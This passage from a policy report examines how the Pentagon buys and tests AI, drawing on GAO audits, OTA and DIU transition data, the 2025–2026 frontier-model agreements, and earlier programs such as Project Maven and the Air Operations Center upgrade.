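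### Where the case is weakest

The argument in this section assumes that tests can find the dangerous faults. Common faults are easy to find, but rare ones take many trials. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. If the division receives 300 reports a night, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean losing about two reports a week. The testers' estimate also holds only if the test reports resemble the real ones, and an enemy who plants text in the division's traffic will look for something the testers did not try.

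The shortage of testers is a more immediate problem. Kane and Chaudhry would have a leader from the Pentagon's Responsible AI Office run the rebuilding project, but they admit that the office has lost much of its capacity. In the meantime, the Pentagon relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide. If Congress made independent testing compulsory now, either new models would wait in a long line or officials would sign off on tests that nobody had really done. The proposal therefore needs money and people before a mandate. Outside laboratories that already do classified evaluations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, are the most likely place to find testers quickly.

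Matching checks to risk also assumes that someone can predict how a tool will be used. That is much easier for a missile than for the summarizer, which starts as a reading aid and would need no special approval under Gillibrand's bill. But a staff officer might ask it which enemy positions appear most often in the week's reports and pass the answer to the people who plan strikes. The tool would then be providing intelligence support for lethal targeting without any new purchase, and the officer may not think to report the change.

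## The case that buying skill matters more than the route

A third position is that the buyer's skill matters more than the choice of contract. Most of the evidence for it comes from GAO's audits and from decades of studies by software reformers, although GAO does not rank the two. Its proponents argue that the law already allows the Pentagon to buy software quickly, and that results depend on whether buyers have technical experts to call on, say clearly what they need, write contract terms that protect the government, and remember what went wrong last time.

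The legal part of this argument is mostly right. Agencies have great latitude in how they buy AI, according to GAO. Congress exempted software-pathway programs from the old requirements process in the defense act for fiscal year 2020, and federal law directs the military to prefer commercial products. The Pentagon often does not act on that preference. *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025), an Atlantic Council study, found that the Pentagon's culture still favors building software even where a commercial product exists.

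### What GAO examined

The best evidence specifically on AI purchases is the review GAO published in April 2026, after 18 months of work. It covered 13 purchases, of which four were at the Pentagon, four at the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at the General Services Administration (GSA). The auditors read the 44 contracts and agreements behind these purchases and interviewed the officials involved. They also spoke to Commerce Department staff, mostly about government-wide AI work led by the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

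GAO picked the 13 to cover different kinds of AI, contract types and stages of purchase. It warns that nobody can generalize from a sample chosen this way. The Pentagon's four came from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. They were the Air Force's chatbot NIPRGPT, the Army's targeting software for a new combat vehicle, Project Linchpin and Maven.

Only four of the 13 purchases involved generative AI, which produces text or images. GAO looked at the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with frontier AI companies in less depth, so its findings apply to frontier models only indirectly.

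### The trade-offs

GAO found buyers weighing several choices, and in each one the faster or more flexible option leaves more to the buyer's judgment.

An agency can write its own requirement or accept what a supplier offers. If the Army division writes a requirement for its summarizer, it can put a limit on missed reports into the contract, but the process may be long. If a supplier adds a summarizing feature to software the division already rents, the staff could have it within days, but the contract would not specify how good the summaries must be or what happens if they get worse.

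The choice between a standard contract and an OTA is probably the best support for the argument that buying skill matters more than the route. A standard contract includes standard clauses, some of which let the government examine a company's costs. An OTA does not always include them, so officials must decide which protections to ask for. An experienced officer can use that freedom to get a better deal, but an inexperienced one may forget to ask for notice before the supplier changes the model, and no standard clause will require it. Hegseth's decision to make OTAs a default on the software pathway therefore made inexperience riskier.

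The Air Force used a partnership intermediary agreement, a less familiar arrangement, for its chatbot. It worked through the Wright Brothers Institute, a nonprofit, partly to get expert help in assessing the technology.

Buyers must also decide whether to treat AI as a product or a service. GAO found that a service is often preferable because the results need constant checking, so the buyer's work continues after signing. The Army can inspect a truck on delivery and accept it, but somebody would have to judge the quality of the summarizer's output month after month and know enough to dispute the supplier's account of it.

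### Where buyers struggle

GAO built its list of problems from interviews. It took the difficulties that officials at most of the agencies mentioned, grouped the most common into six areas, and checked that all five agencies faced them. Two of the examples below come from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of Homeland Security.

| Challenge | An example from GAO's review |
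|---|---|
| Too few technical experts | VA staff who were buying software to help assess benefits claims struggled to set useful criteria for choosing a supplier. |
| Rights to data | FEMA bought a tool that assesses disaster damage from aerial images, but did not obtain the rights it needed to share the results with state and other federal partners. |
| Slow timelines and old contract methods | FEMA could not meet its deadlines with a new contract for an AI planning tool, so it used an existing one. It then could not require the supplier to test improvements to the tool. |
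| Requirements and contract terms | VA's standard security wording did not meet the needs of the benefits project, so the staff began writing fuller terms. |
| Testing before and after purchase | GSA staff run leading models through a set of performance tests, partly to find out whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. |
| Price and total cost | Project Linchpin staff said buyers often budget for training a model and overlook the computing infrastructure that it needs for years afterwards. |

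A different type of contract would not have solved most of these problems. FEMA could have failed to secure data rights under an OTA as easily as under a standard contract. The planning tool is the one clear case in which the route caused the trouble, because FEMA lost control over testing by taking a faster route.

GAO also found that a lack of expertise can slow a purchase. Officials buying a network-monitoring tool for Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency reported delays because they had trouble getting access to data scientists and security experts. This supports Kane and Chaudhry's point that waiving rules does not provide engineers.

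The evidence is limited because officials were describing their own difficulties, and it is easier to blame a shortage of experts than one's own decisions. GAO did not compare the results of well-staffed and poorly staffed teams, so its review shows that buyers feel the lack of expertise but not how much better they would buy with it.

### Nobody was writing the lessons down

GAO's central finding is that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned from buying AI. Officials said this was because no policy required them to. GAO confirmed this by checking the agencies' AI policies, although some of the policies described the practice favorably.

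One of the VA purchases was a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. VA retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. The staff did not document what they had learned, although it would have been useful elsewhere in the department, which has several other AI purchases meant to prevent suicide.

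FEMA staff noticed that their damage-assessment model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions that looked unlike its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record, and FEMA later extended its use of that supplier for another 12 months. Other FEMA staff could have relied on the model after a disaster without knowing its weaknesses. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

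In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to share knowledge about buying AI, including model contract clauses, through an online repository that GSA would develop. Agencies can share this knowledge only if they record it. Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own, and that clauses other agencies had already vetted would help.

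Some teams did learn from their own purchases. Maven's managers found their early contract requirements too vague and wrote firmer ones into later contracts. The GSA staff behind USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to several companies' models, reused contract terms that had worked before. They also chose to pay by usage instead of buying a license for everyone, because they expected most employees to use the platform lightly. An Army division would face the same pricing question with its summarizer, but nobody is currently required to tell it what GSA found.

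Some lessons would go out of date quickly. If a division recorded that its model confused two villages with similar names, the supplier might fix the fault in the next release, making the warning misleading. Lessons about contracts should last longer. A clause that secures the right to share results, or requires notice before a model changes, is as useful for next year's model as for this year's.

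GAO recommended that the Pentagon require officials to collect such lessons and send them to the repository. The Pentagon agreed in a single sentence in its formal reply, dated March 13, 2026, but gave no plan or date. In the response GAO reproduces alongside it, Homeland Security promised to update its guidance by July. GAO still lists the Pentagon recommendation as open and has not confirmed any action.

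In June 2023, GAO urged the Pentagon and the military departments to write guidance on buying AI, and the Pentagon agreed. The Pentagon had also assigned the CDAO a separate toolkit of model clauses and evaluation criteria in 2022, which was still under development in September 2025. The procurement revision that Trump ordered for October 2026 would be a natural place to add a rule on recording lessons, but the Pentagon has not announced one.

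### What reformers have said since 1987

The case for putting buying skill first is older than frontier models. In May 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon on technology, published *Software Is Never Done*, a study that Congress had ordered. In it, McQuade, Murray and colleagues (2019) argued that software differs from hardware because its makers have to keep improving it for as long as anyone uses it.

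Advocates of removing barriers would agree with much of the study. The board called speed the most important measure for managing software. It argued that faster delivery is also safer, because developers hear about faults from users sooner. It wanted new software to reach users within six months, with improvements every three months after that.

But the board also wanted the government to employ people who understand software, even when a contractor writes all of it. These employees can see when a company is taking a bad technical approach or wasting money. Without them on the core team, the board wrote, it is "impossible to effectively monitor and manage outsourced projects." Monitoring is harder with a rented frontier model, since the buyer cannot inspect the supplier's work in detail and has to judge it by results.

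The board concluded that the existing system worked for software only through "enormous effort and creativity." Its examples included Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that had delivered good software under the old rules. It took Kessel Run as proof that the rules made speed exhausting, though the case could also be read as proof that they permitted speed. The board asked for a new pathway and a single budget category for software, as well as better careers for technical staff.

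It was written with little expectation of success. The first question in its FAQ was whether people had recommended all this before, and the answer was yes. A panel led by the computer scientist Fred Brooks had made many of the same points in 1987.

### Rules changed faster than the workforce

Since 2019 the Pentagon has done much more to change its rules for buying software than to strengthen its workforce. GAO's *Software Acquisition* (2023) tracked 17 recommendations from the board and a second advisory panel. The Pentagon had acted at least partly on all of them, and had largely carried out those on streamlining software buying and testing a new way to fund it. But it had left some recommended actions undone for 13 of the 17, including setting up a cadre of software developers. Officials replied that they had met the intent of the recommendations and that some actions were impractical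 or out of date.

McNamara and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. Nearly 75 programs were using the software pathway, which did not exist when the board wrote. But the Pentagon had assigned only a handful of staff to the cadre of experts that Congress, in the defense act for fiscal year 2022, had told it to create to advise on buying software. The commission called for 50 to 100 experienced engineers to advise program offices and commands, not to write code. Even 100 would be little more than one for each program on the pathway.

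Some of the commission's members had a stake in its recommendation that the Pentagon buy commercial software by default, because they were executives at companies that sell software to the military. Trae Stephens, a venture investor who had served on the 2019 board, was also a commissioner, so the two bodies were not fully independent of each other. But GAO, which had nothing to sell, reached much the same conclusion about the shortage of experts.

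Progress on the cadre has been slow since then. In January 2026 the Pentagon told GAO that it was adding staff and drafting a founding memo, charter and strategy, which it expected to finish by September, nearly five years after Congress acted. The Pentagon has also declined to write the workforce plan for software staff that GAO had recommended, arguing that its 2023 plan for cyber staff already covers them.

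Meanwhile, the Pentagon shed about 10 percent of its civilian staff in 2025 and did not consistently analyze the effects, according to Lyskawa (2026), in *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts*. Of the 48 programs that GAO assessed for its 2026 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, 40 reported workforce problems, according to MeriTalk. Staff cuts affected 37 of them, and 33 had trouble hiring or keeping people. Most of these programs are not AI purchases, and the figures do not show how many of the people who left understood software. But the Pentagon has been giving its buyers more freedom while losing staff, which is a bad combination if skill matters more than the route.

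The years since 2019 could have been a rough test of the argument, because the rules changed a great deal and the workforce changed much less. But the Pentagon has not always measured the results. GAO found that in March 2025 all 11 of the Pentagon's major business IT programs that were developing software reported using modern iterative methods, but three did not use the required tools for tracking progress and customer satisfaction.

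### Whether skill can arrive in time

Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, which is too little time to train a workforce. In an August 2020 training plan, the Department of Defense (2020) admitted that its program managers and contracting officers often had limited familiarity with software. A clearance takes most of a year and suppliers release a model every four months, so two or three models could come out before a newly hired engineer starts classified work.

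Most of the skill goes into work done before the 30 days begin, so this objection is weaker than it looks. An experienced buyer can write one agreement for the division's summarizer that covers the supplier's later models, ties payment to use, and lets the Army test each version on reports the supplier has never seen. After that, the Army can check each release without negotiating again. But the Pentagon has already signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, so better buyers would now mostly help with renewals and with the tools the services build around the models.

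Bringing in experts is quicker than training them. McNamara and colleagues suggest using reservists, short-term appointments and exchanges with industry. They think engineers with ten to fifteen years of experience are the most likely to come, since the Pentagon struggles to compete for senior people. However, many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that sell them, and an engineer on loan from one AI company should not help the Army choose between that company and its rivals. The commission acknowledges that bringing in more short-term staff would mean revising conflict-of-interest rules.

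Recording lessons is the only part of the program that could start almost immediately. It needs a short policy, a few hours from each team and someone to keep the repository in order. This is so little work that the Pentagon's failure to set a date is hard to explain.

GAO concludes that it is "too soon to tell" which buying approaches will work best. A senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the search engines of the early 2000s, and warned agencies against committing to the equivalent of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves shortly before a company like Google comes to dominate. If nobody yet knows which approach is best, officials who can judge each case are more valuable. But GAO has not shown that skill matters more than the route, and its sample could not have shown it.

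The claim that the law already allows speed is weakest on funding. The Pentagon's financial rules divide funds by purpose, and McNamara and colleagues report that programs can spend months or years arguing over which kind of money may pay for software. Operational commands usually have only operating funds. The division could probably use those to rent a model for an annual fee, but connecting the model to its report feeds could count as engineering and integration, which the rules assign to research funds. Skill in writing contracts would not let the division pay for that work without research funds.

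## Do faster agreements lead to faster fielding?

In April 2025, a month after Hegseth made OTAs and CSOs the default for buying software, Trump signed an executive order telling the Pentagon to prefer OTAs for its purchases in general. The record so far shows that OTAs often take a few months off the time to sign an agreement, but signing is usually a small part of the wait for new technology. This weakens the rationale for both orders, which is that slow contracting is a large part of why new technology reaches troops late. The Pentagon also lacks figures on how often a quick agreement ends with a tool in regular use.

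### What a prototype OTA allows

An OTA starts as what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper", so the officer and the company can exchange draft wording as they negotiate. The rules for competitive standard contracts generally restrict such exchanges while companies are bidding.

The four legal conditions for a prototype OTA are not much of a barrier. Significant participation by a nontraditional contractor is enough on its own, and agreements that reported it received about 94 percent of the Pentagon's OTA money in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. In the weapon programs that GAO sampled, the nontraditional company was usually a subcontractor to a traditional firm such as Raytheon or Lockheed Martin.

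Under the law, a new military use of commercial technology also counts as a prototype. The model inside the Army's summarizer is a finished product, but connecting it to Secret reports would be new, so the Army could use a prototype OTA.

The main attraction of a prototype OTA is that a program can move to production without a second competition. This route is also the only way to get a production OTA. Officials on two weapon programs told GAO that avoiding a second competition mattered more to them than the type of contract that came next.

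The government gives up some protection in return. Under a standard contract, it can end the deal on its own, but the contractor generally cannot. Some OTAs let the company leave without the government's consent. If the company is developing an experimental vehicle, its exit might delay the program, but a division that reads a model's summaries every morning could lose them in the middle of an operation. An experienced agreements officer would probably refuse such a clause or demand a long notice period, but one part of the Pentagon told GAO that it had turned down requests for production OTAs because it lacked experienced officers.

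### How much time the agreements save

Officials who have used OTAs mostly say they are faster. One official told GAO that companies usually need three to six months to answer a standard solicitation but only one or two months to answer an OTA solicitation. Space Force officials buying missile-warning software cut two to three months from a selection process they had expected to take five months, partly by hearing oral presentations. Army officials reported that their internal reviews were at least two months shorter.

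These are estimates by people who chose the option that looked faster, and nobody made the same purchase both ways. The time to award an OTA also varied, from about one month to 16 months in GAO's sample. The Pentagon's guide to OTAs calls it a myth that they are always quicker, since officers can spend a long time negotiating when every term is open. Some programs later lose part of the time they saved. One spent up to three extra months meeting the FAR's requirements when it moved to a standard contract.

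Hegseth's order had little visible effect at first. According to GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025), defense organizations reported 2,069 awards and changes to OTAs from April to June 2025, against 1,979 in the same months of 2024. Total OTA spending rose only from about $3.8 billion in the quarter he signed the order to $4.0 billion in the next, because increases in the Air Force and Navy barely outweighed a fall in the Army. Army spending through CSOs dropped from $18.4 million to $3.8 million, and the Navy spent nothing through them.

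GovWin concluded too early that the order appeared "stillborn". A competition that opened in March would have produced few awards by June, and the Army did not issue its own memo favoring CSOs and OTAs until August 2026.

### What happens after the prototype

The Pentagon obligated, or legally committed, $62.9 billion through OTAs in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, including $56.3 billion for prototypes. In 2024, it obligated over $16 billion for prototypes and $2 billion for production OTAs.

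The Pentagon may buy more of its prototypes than it appears to, because a successful prototype can move to a standard contract, and the Pentagon does not systematically track those. Officials instead ask each agreements officer for a list once a year. For fiscal year 2023, they reported 48 standard production contracts that followed prototype OTAs. GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts and most of the rest were OTAs. Officials said they had left a field out of the request by mistake. The Pentagon agreed in 2025 to set up proper tracking, but until it does, nobody can work out what share of prototypes reached the troops.

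The 18 weapon programs in GAO's sample give a partial picture:

| Plan after the prototype OTA | Programs |
|---|---|
| Standard contracts for more development, then production | 10 |
| Direct award of production work to the prototype's maker | 2 |
| Further prototype OTAs only | 2 |
| Undecided | 4 |

The Army signed prototype OTAs for an air defense vehicle in 2018 and 2019, fielded the first vehicles in 2021 and equipped a battalion by fiscal year 2024. It also began developing a self-propelled howitzer under an OTA in 2019, but the howitzer's new turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing, and the Army canceled it in 2023. GAO attributed the failure to immature technology, not to the OTA.

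The Pentagon had a similar problem with a software system to support background investigations. It signed a prototype OTA in 2018 and planned to have the system fully running in 2019, but it was still awarding the production OTA in 2021, and the program had no reliable schedule. An early production award also does not prove that a product works, as the Army found with Microsoft's augmented-reality headset. Pentagon officials told GAO that a well-written OTA cannot make up for a poorly planned purchase.

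### Two ways to count DIU's successes

DIU is a better test than the weapon programs because it buys commercial technology and its purpose is speed. It made 450 prototype agreements in fiscal years 2016 to 2023, and 62 of them, about 14 percent, moved to production. However, DIU reports a success rate of 51 percent.

Both figures are correct. The 51 percent is a share of the projects in which at least one company has finished its prototype. DIU often pays several companies to try different approaches to one problem. For example, it signed nine agreements for a project to link government and commercial communications networks in space. In another project, two companies completed small underwater vehicles for the Navy, and the Navy bought one, which is one success out of one when counting projects but one out of two when counting agreements.

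The 14 percent understates the success rate, because it includes agreements signed in 2022 and 2023 that companies were still carrying out. But the 51 percent is generous, since a project counts as a success even if most of its prototypes did not transition. It also covers far fewer than 450 cases. If the 62 transitions came from half of the projects with a finished prototype, there were at most about 120 such projects.

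Neither number measures use by troops. A production contract can be signed before anyone has the product, and a prototype can be in use without a production contract. DIU's Harmonious Rook project uses commercial data to detect interference with satellite navigation. Officials told GAO that three of its four prototypes were already supporting operations in several organizations.

DIU officials regard a rate of about half as a reasonable level of risk, and say that some prototypes work but never find long-term funding. William Russell, the GAO director responsible for the review, said that DIU had shown it could quickly prototype and deliver commercial technology, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog spotlights need for clear metrics to assess DIU’s impacts*. But he criticized DIU for having no measurable goals for its next task, delivering that technology on a large scale.

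### Adding up the months

DIU takes an average of about 172 days to sign a prototype agreement, nearly twice its 90-day goal, and it missed that goal for 85 percent of its awards. Officials looked into the causes in fiscal year 2023 and kept the goal, although they described it as an ideal they could not reach soon. After signing, the prototype is supposed to take another 12 to 24 months.

| Length of prototype | Total if DIU signs in 90 days | Total at the 172-day average |
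|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| 24 months | 27 months | 30 months |

The usual path takes about one and a half to two and a half years. If the division's supplier releases a model every four months, the Army would finish its prototype four to seven releases after the company made its proposal. The model pitched to the staff might no longer be on sale by then.

Signing agreements faster would help only a little. If DIU met its 90-day goal every time, it would save 82 days on average, or between 9 and 15 percent of the total time.

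The total also leaves out the time DIU spends understanding the military's problem before it invites companies to apply, and the time it takes to move a finished prototype into production. DIU has no fixed time for either. The move to production can take longer than any other stage. The companies finished their underwater vehicles in 2019, but the Navy did not sign a production contract until 2023.

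### Starting with technology that works

The Pentagon has also tried to save time with the middle tier of acquisition, its five-year management pathway. Results depended heavily on how mature a program's technology was at entry. GAO's July 2026 assessment of weapon programs found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, usually meaning that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a realistic environment. Eight of the 18 were still on the pathway, and seven of those still had immature technology. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years.

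A deadline can also lead a program to cut testing. The Air Force reduced the planned flight tests of a hypersonic cruise missile from seven to five and still had almost no slack in the schedule, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. The program office for an Army air defense missile learned only through its own assessment that some technologies were less mature than the contractors had reported. Doing their own assessments would also be a good habit for anyone buying an AI model.

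GAO recommended that programs seeking rapid delivery start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. Most of these programs build missiles, satellites and vehicles, so their five-year schedules are a poor guide to software, but the advice still applies. A frontier model is more like the F-15EX than the howitzer because it arrives as a working product with many users. Its performance on a new task is uncertain. Millions of people may use a model to summarize documents without anyone knowing how it handles several hundred Army reports that contradict one another.

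### When the product already exists

The estimate of one and a half to two and a half years comes from projects in which companies had to build or adapt something substantial. It is probably too long for the summarizer, which would use a hosted model that is already running. The Army would still need to connect the report feeds, set access controls and test the results, but that could take only months.

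Contract speed matters more when the prototype is quick to build. If the summarizer prototype took three months, a 172-day wait for a signature would be nearly two-thirds of the total time. This is the best argument for quick AI agreements, although it applies mainly to the first purchase.

But buyers may not need an OTA. In August 2025 the General Services Administration and OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for organizations, to the whole federal government for $1 per agency. Agencies needed no prototype because GSA (2025) sold it through its existing price lists, which are part of the standard contracting system. That product would not have suited the division's Secret reports. However, Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the Pentagon had approved Microsoft's cloud version of OpenAI's technology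 for the highest classification level months before OpenAI received its own OTA. When Anthropic announced its OTA, it also said that its first federal deployments had begun more than a year earlier.

In these cases, the government could get frontier models without waiting for an OTA with the model's maker. The price lists helped with unclassified work, and the big cloud companies helped with classified work.

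### What the 2025 agreements bought

The CDAO's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the clearest example of OTAs for frontier models. OpenAI's came in June 2025, according to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), though people usually date all four to July, when the CDAO announced them together. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the other three, but with the name AIQ Phase LLC instead of xAI. AIQ Phase must be xAI, because the Pentagon named xAI as one of the four winners that day, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

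The $200 million that news reports gave as the value of each agreement was a ceiling, not a commitment to spend. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company at signing, about 1 percent of that ceiling. Across all four agreements, it had committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million.

The sum for OpenAI had barely changed by the end of March 2026. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, listed a total of $2.0 million, although the Pentagon had by then extended the agreement by a year to June 2027. The true figure may be higher, because the Pentagon publishes contract data about 90 days late and may leave out payments for classified work. Still, HigherGov lists more money, $3.5 million, for a separate and little-noticed one-year OTA that U.S. Cyber Command signed with OpenAI in October 2025 for training on an AI platform.

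The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief officials on how their models performed, run seminars and war games, and forecast the risks of upcoming models. In return, the Pentagon could share test data and briefings on its missions.

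Some of this is what a buyer with few experts needs. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest in forecasting the risks of their own products. She wanted independent assessment. Officials could reasonably use a supplier's forecast as a list of things to test, if someone else does the testing.

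The agreements expanded through amendments. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of its agreement on February 6, 2026. On February 27, the company signed another that allowed the military to use its models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign a similar extension in a dispute over limits on use, while Google and xAI soon agreed to theirs.

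This is good evidence for flexible agreements, because the Pentagon could extend an existing deal to a much more sensitive setting within weeks. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the February deal "definitely rushed", and OpenAI had signed its first agreement eight months before. The amendment also provided for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including in the combatant commands that run operations. The engineers' work, which a contract alone could not supply, may have mattered more to fielding than the speed of signing.

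The amendments make it harder to tell a prototype from a fielded product. At the end of March, HigherGov still listed OpenAI's agreement as a prototype, a month after the company agreed to put its models on live classified networks. The Pentagon normally has to judge a prototype successful before it makes a production award. If the Pentagon can reach real users by amending the prototype agreement, it can field a model without making that judgment. That saves time but removes one of the few points at which someone must formally decide whether the product worked.

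### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", a phrase at the center of the dispute over limits. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and "Impact Level 7", a semi-official label for more sensitive networks.

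Oracle joined later the same day. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalizing details. Officials did not disclose the value of the deals, when the models would be deployed or which would come first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026).

So "agreement" covered at least two stages, and in some cases the announcement came before the contract. All eight companies would appear equally fast if speed were measured by the date of the press release. For the Army division, the useful date would be when a particular model became available on its own Secret network with the report feeds connected, and the Pentagon has not published such dates.

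In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked move away from Claude and "early enterprise deployments" of models tuned for the military. That was more than six months after OpenAI's February amendment and four months after the May announcement. These intervals are only a rough measure of the time between agreement and fielding, because replacing Claude took work that a new user would not face, and some units may have had the new models earlier without saying so. Still, the Pentagon needed months to put the models to work even though it was treating the move as urgent, the models already existed, and the main agreements were in place.

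## What earlier military software programs show

The Pentagon had trouble turning contracts into working software long before it began buying frontier models. Four earlier programs each test one of the three views. Project Maven, the military's first big AI program, put speed first and left the contract terms for later. The Air Force upgraded its air operations centers under the traditional rules until the project collapsed, then gave the work to a fast-moving unit that postponed independent testing. The Army set out to develop intelligence software without properly checking whether a company already sold it. It also bought thousands of augmented-reality headsets through a fast-track agreement before it knew that soldiers could use them. Auditors and judges scrutinized these programs partly because something seemed wrong, so the four cases are useful for seeing how military software fails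 but are weak evidence of how often it does.

### Project Maven

On April 26, 2017, the deputy defense secretary created a small team, soon known as Project Maven, to speed up the military's use of AI. The team started with drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. By December, its algorithms were picking out objects in footage from the campaign against the Islamic State. Advocates of adopting first want this kind of pace, with eight months between a memo and troops using the software in the field.

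The Pentagon gained some of that speed by funding Maven without well-defined or documented requirements. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now uses Maven to analyze imagery, told GAO that this left the contracts too unclear to hold the companies to delivering something every week, as they needed to.

An earlier review seems to contradict this. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) covered four contracts and a research agreement that the Pentagon awarded between September 2018 and February 2020. Three contracts went to ECS Federal, one went to MORSE Corporation, and Carnegie Mellon University led the research. The inspectors concluded that officials had monitored all five properly.

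Both accounts can be right. The inspectors were checking whether officials followed the rules and the contracts, and officials can follow a vague contract without getting what they need from it. Maven's team also made up for vague terms by supervising the work closely. Its members spoke to contractors daily, reviewed progress and spending with them weekly, and invented new performance measures along the way. They organized development into 90-day "sprints", each with agreed tasks. One official said AI projects needed this much supervision because few people in the Pentagon understood how companies develop AI.

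This is good evidence that skill matters more than the route, but a few capable people who can run a vague contract by hand cannot do so for every AI purchase in the department, and their methods may be lost when they leave. The DoD Inspector General found that the team had not written down its methods. By the end of the review, the team had produced standard procedures and an acquisition guide, and the Pentagon's acquisition office had agreed to consider spreading the methods more widely. More than four years later, GAO found that the department still did not require anyone to record lessons from buying AI.

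Maven's managers improved their own buying. They awarded fairly small contracts to several companies and tested the results before committing to larger ones. They brought software engineers, testers and security experts into purchasing decisions, and studied costs over several years to estimate the expense of keeping the system running. They also held a two-day meeting on data rights for lawyers, program staff and contracting officers, although officials told GAO that they still needed more training on the subject.

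In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, software that suppliers have since built frontier models into. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion.

Starting Maven without firm requirements was defensible, because nobody in 2017 knew what accuracy to ask for. Going so long without them is harder to defend. Officials told GAO for its 2026 review that they were still adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts. The early start also did not guarantee quality, and in 2024 Maven still identified objects less accurately than human analysts.

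### The Air Operations Center and Kessel Run

The Air Force plans and directs air campaigns from command posts called air operations centers. In the 2010s these ran on a system known as 10.1, a collection of 43 applications that many offices maintained. The Air Force hired Northrop Grumman under a standard contract to develop a replacement, version 10.2, which would combine 48 applications in a single system that was easier to update and secure. The dates below come mainly from the DoD Inspector General's *A Critical Change to the Air Operations Center–Weapon System Increment 10.2 Program* (2017).

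| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2007 | The Air Force chooses 10.2 as the replacement. |
| 2013 | Full development begins, with an estimated cost of $375 million. |
| September 2014 | The contracting officer formally warns the company to fix its performance or risk losing the contract. The company does not satisfy the warning. |
| September 2015 | The contracting officer sends a second warning, with the same result. |
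| March 2016 | Officials declare a "critical change", a legal category for programs that are badly late or over budget. |
| September 2016 | The development estimate reaches $745 million. |
| November 2016 | The Air Force assures Congress that its new estimates are reasonable and that no suitable alternative exists. |
| April 2017 | Work stops after senators refuse to provide more money. |
| July 2017 | The Air Force announces that it has canceled the contract. |

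Air & Space Forces Magazine put the estimated lifetime cost at more than $3.5 billion, including procurement and support. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, the Air Force blamed its traditional acquisition strategy, which it said was a poor fit for modern software.

The inspector general found that Air Force officials had underestimated how hard it would be to join 48 applications when other offices controlled many of them. It also found that the contractor began with nine people and only slowly built up to 40, assembled each version of the software by hand, which was slow and caused errors, and gave security too little priority. A more flexible agreement would not have fixed any of these problems. The standard contract let the government threaten termination, but two formal warnings changed little, and work stopped only when Congress cut off the money.

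Oversight was also slow. The inspector general's report of May 4, 2017, made no recommendations because the Air Force had already taken steps to correct the causes of the delay, but the Air Force canceled the contract ten weeks later.

A later traditional software program also ended badly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes a ground control system for GPS satellites that the Space Force terminated in April 2026, after more than 13 years and over $7 billion of development. The Space Force will keep improving the old system instead.

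The Air Force turned to the Pentagon's innovation unit, now DIU, to replace 10.2 with what it called a "pathfinder" project. Defense News' *Air Force cancels Air Operations Center 10.2 contract, starts new Pathfinder effort* (2017) reported that the aim was to find a quicker way to field the update. The project grew into Kessel Run, whose developers worked closely with the software's users. One of its first products, built in months, replaced the whiteboard that staff in Qatar had used to plan aerial refueling. By 2020 Kessel Run was fielding new software that the Air Force called Block 20.

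Kessel Run has since used several of the Pentagon's faster management routes. The Air Force split the work into six middle-tier programs in fiscal year 2019. In October 2021 it moved them to the software pathway and merged them with the old 10.1 program. DOT&E's report *Air Operations Center*, which covers fiscal year 2024, still describes 10.1 as the system's backbone. Seven years of frequent releases had given users new tools but had not replaced 10.1, as 10.2 was supposed to do.

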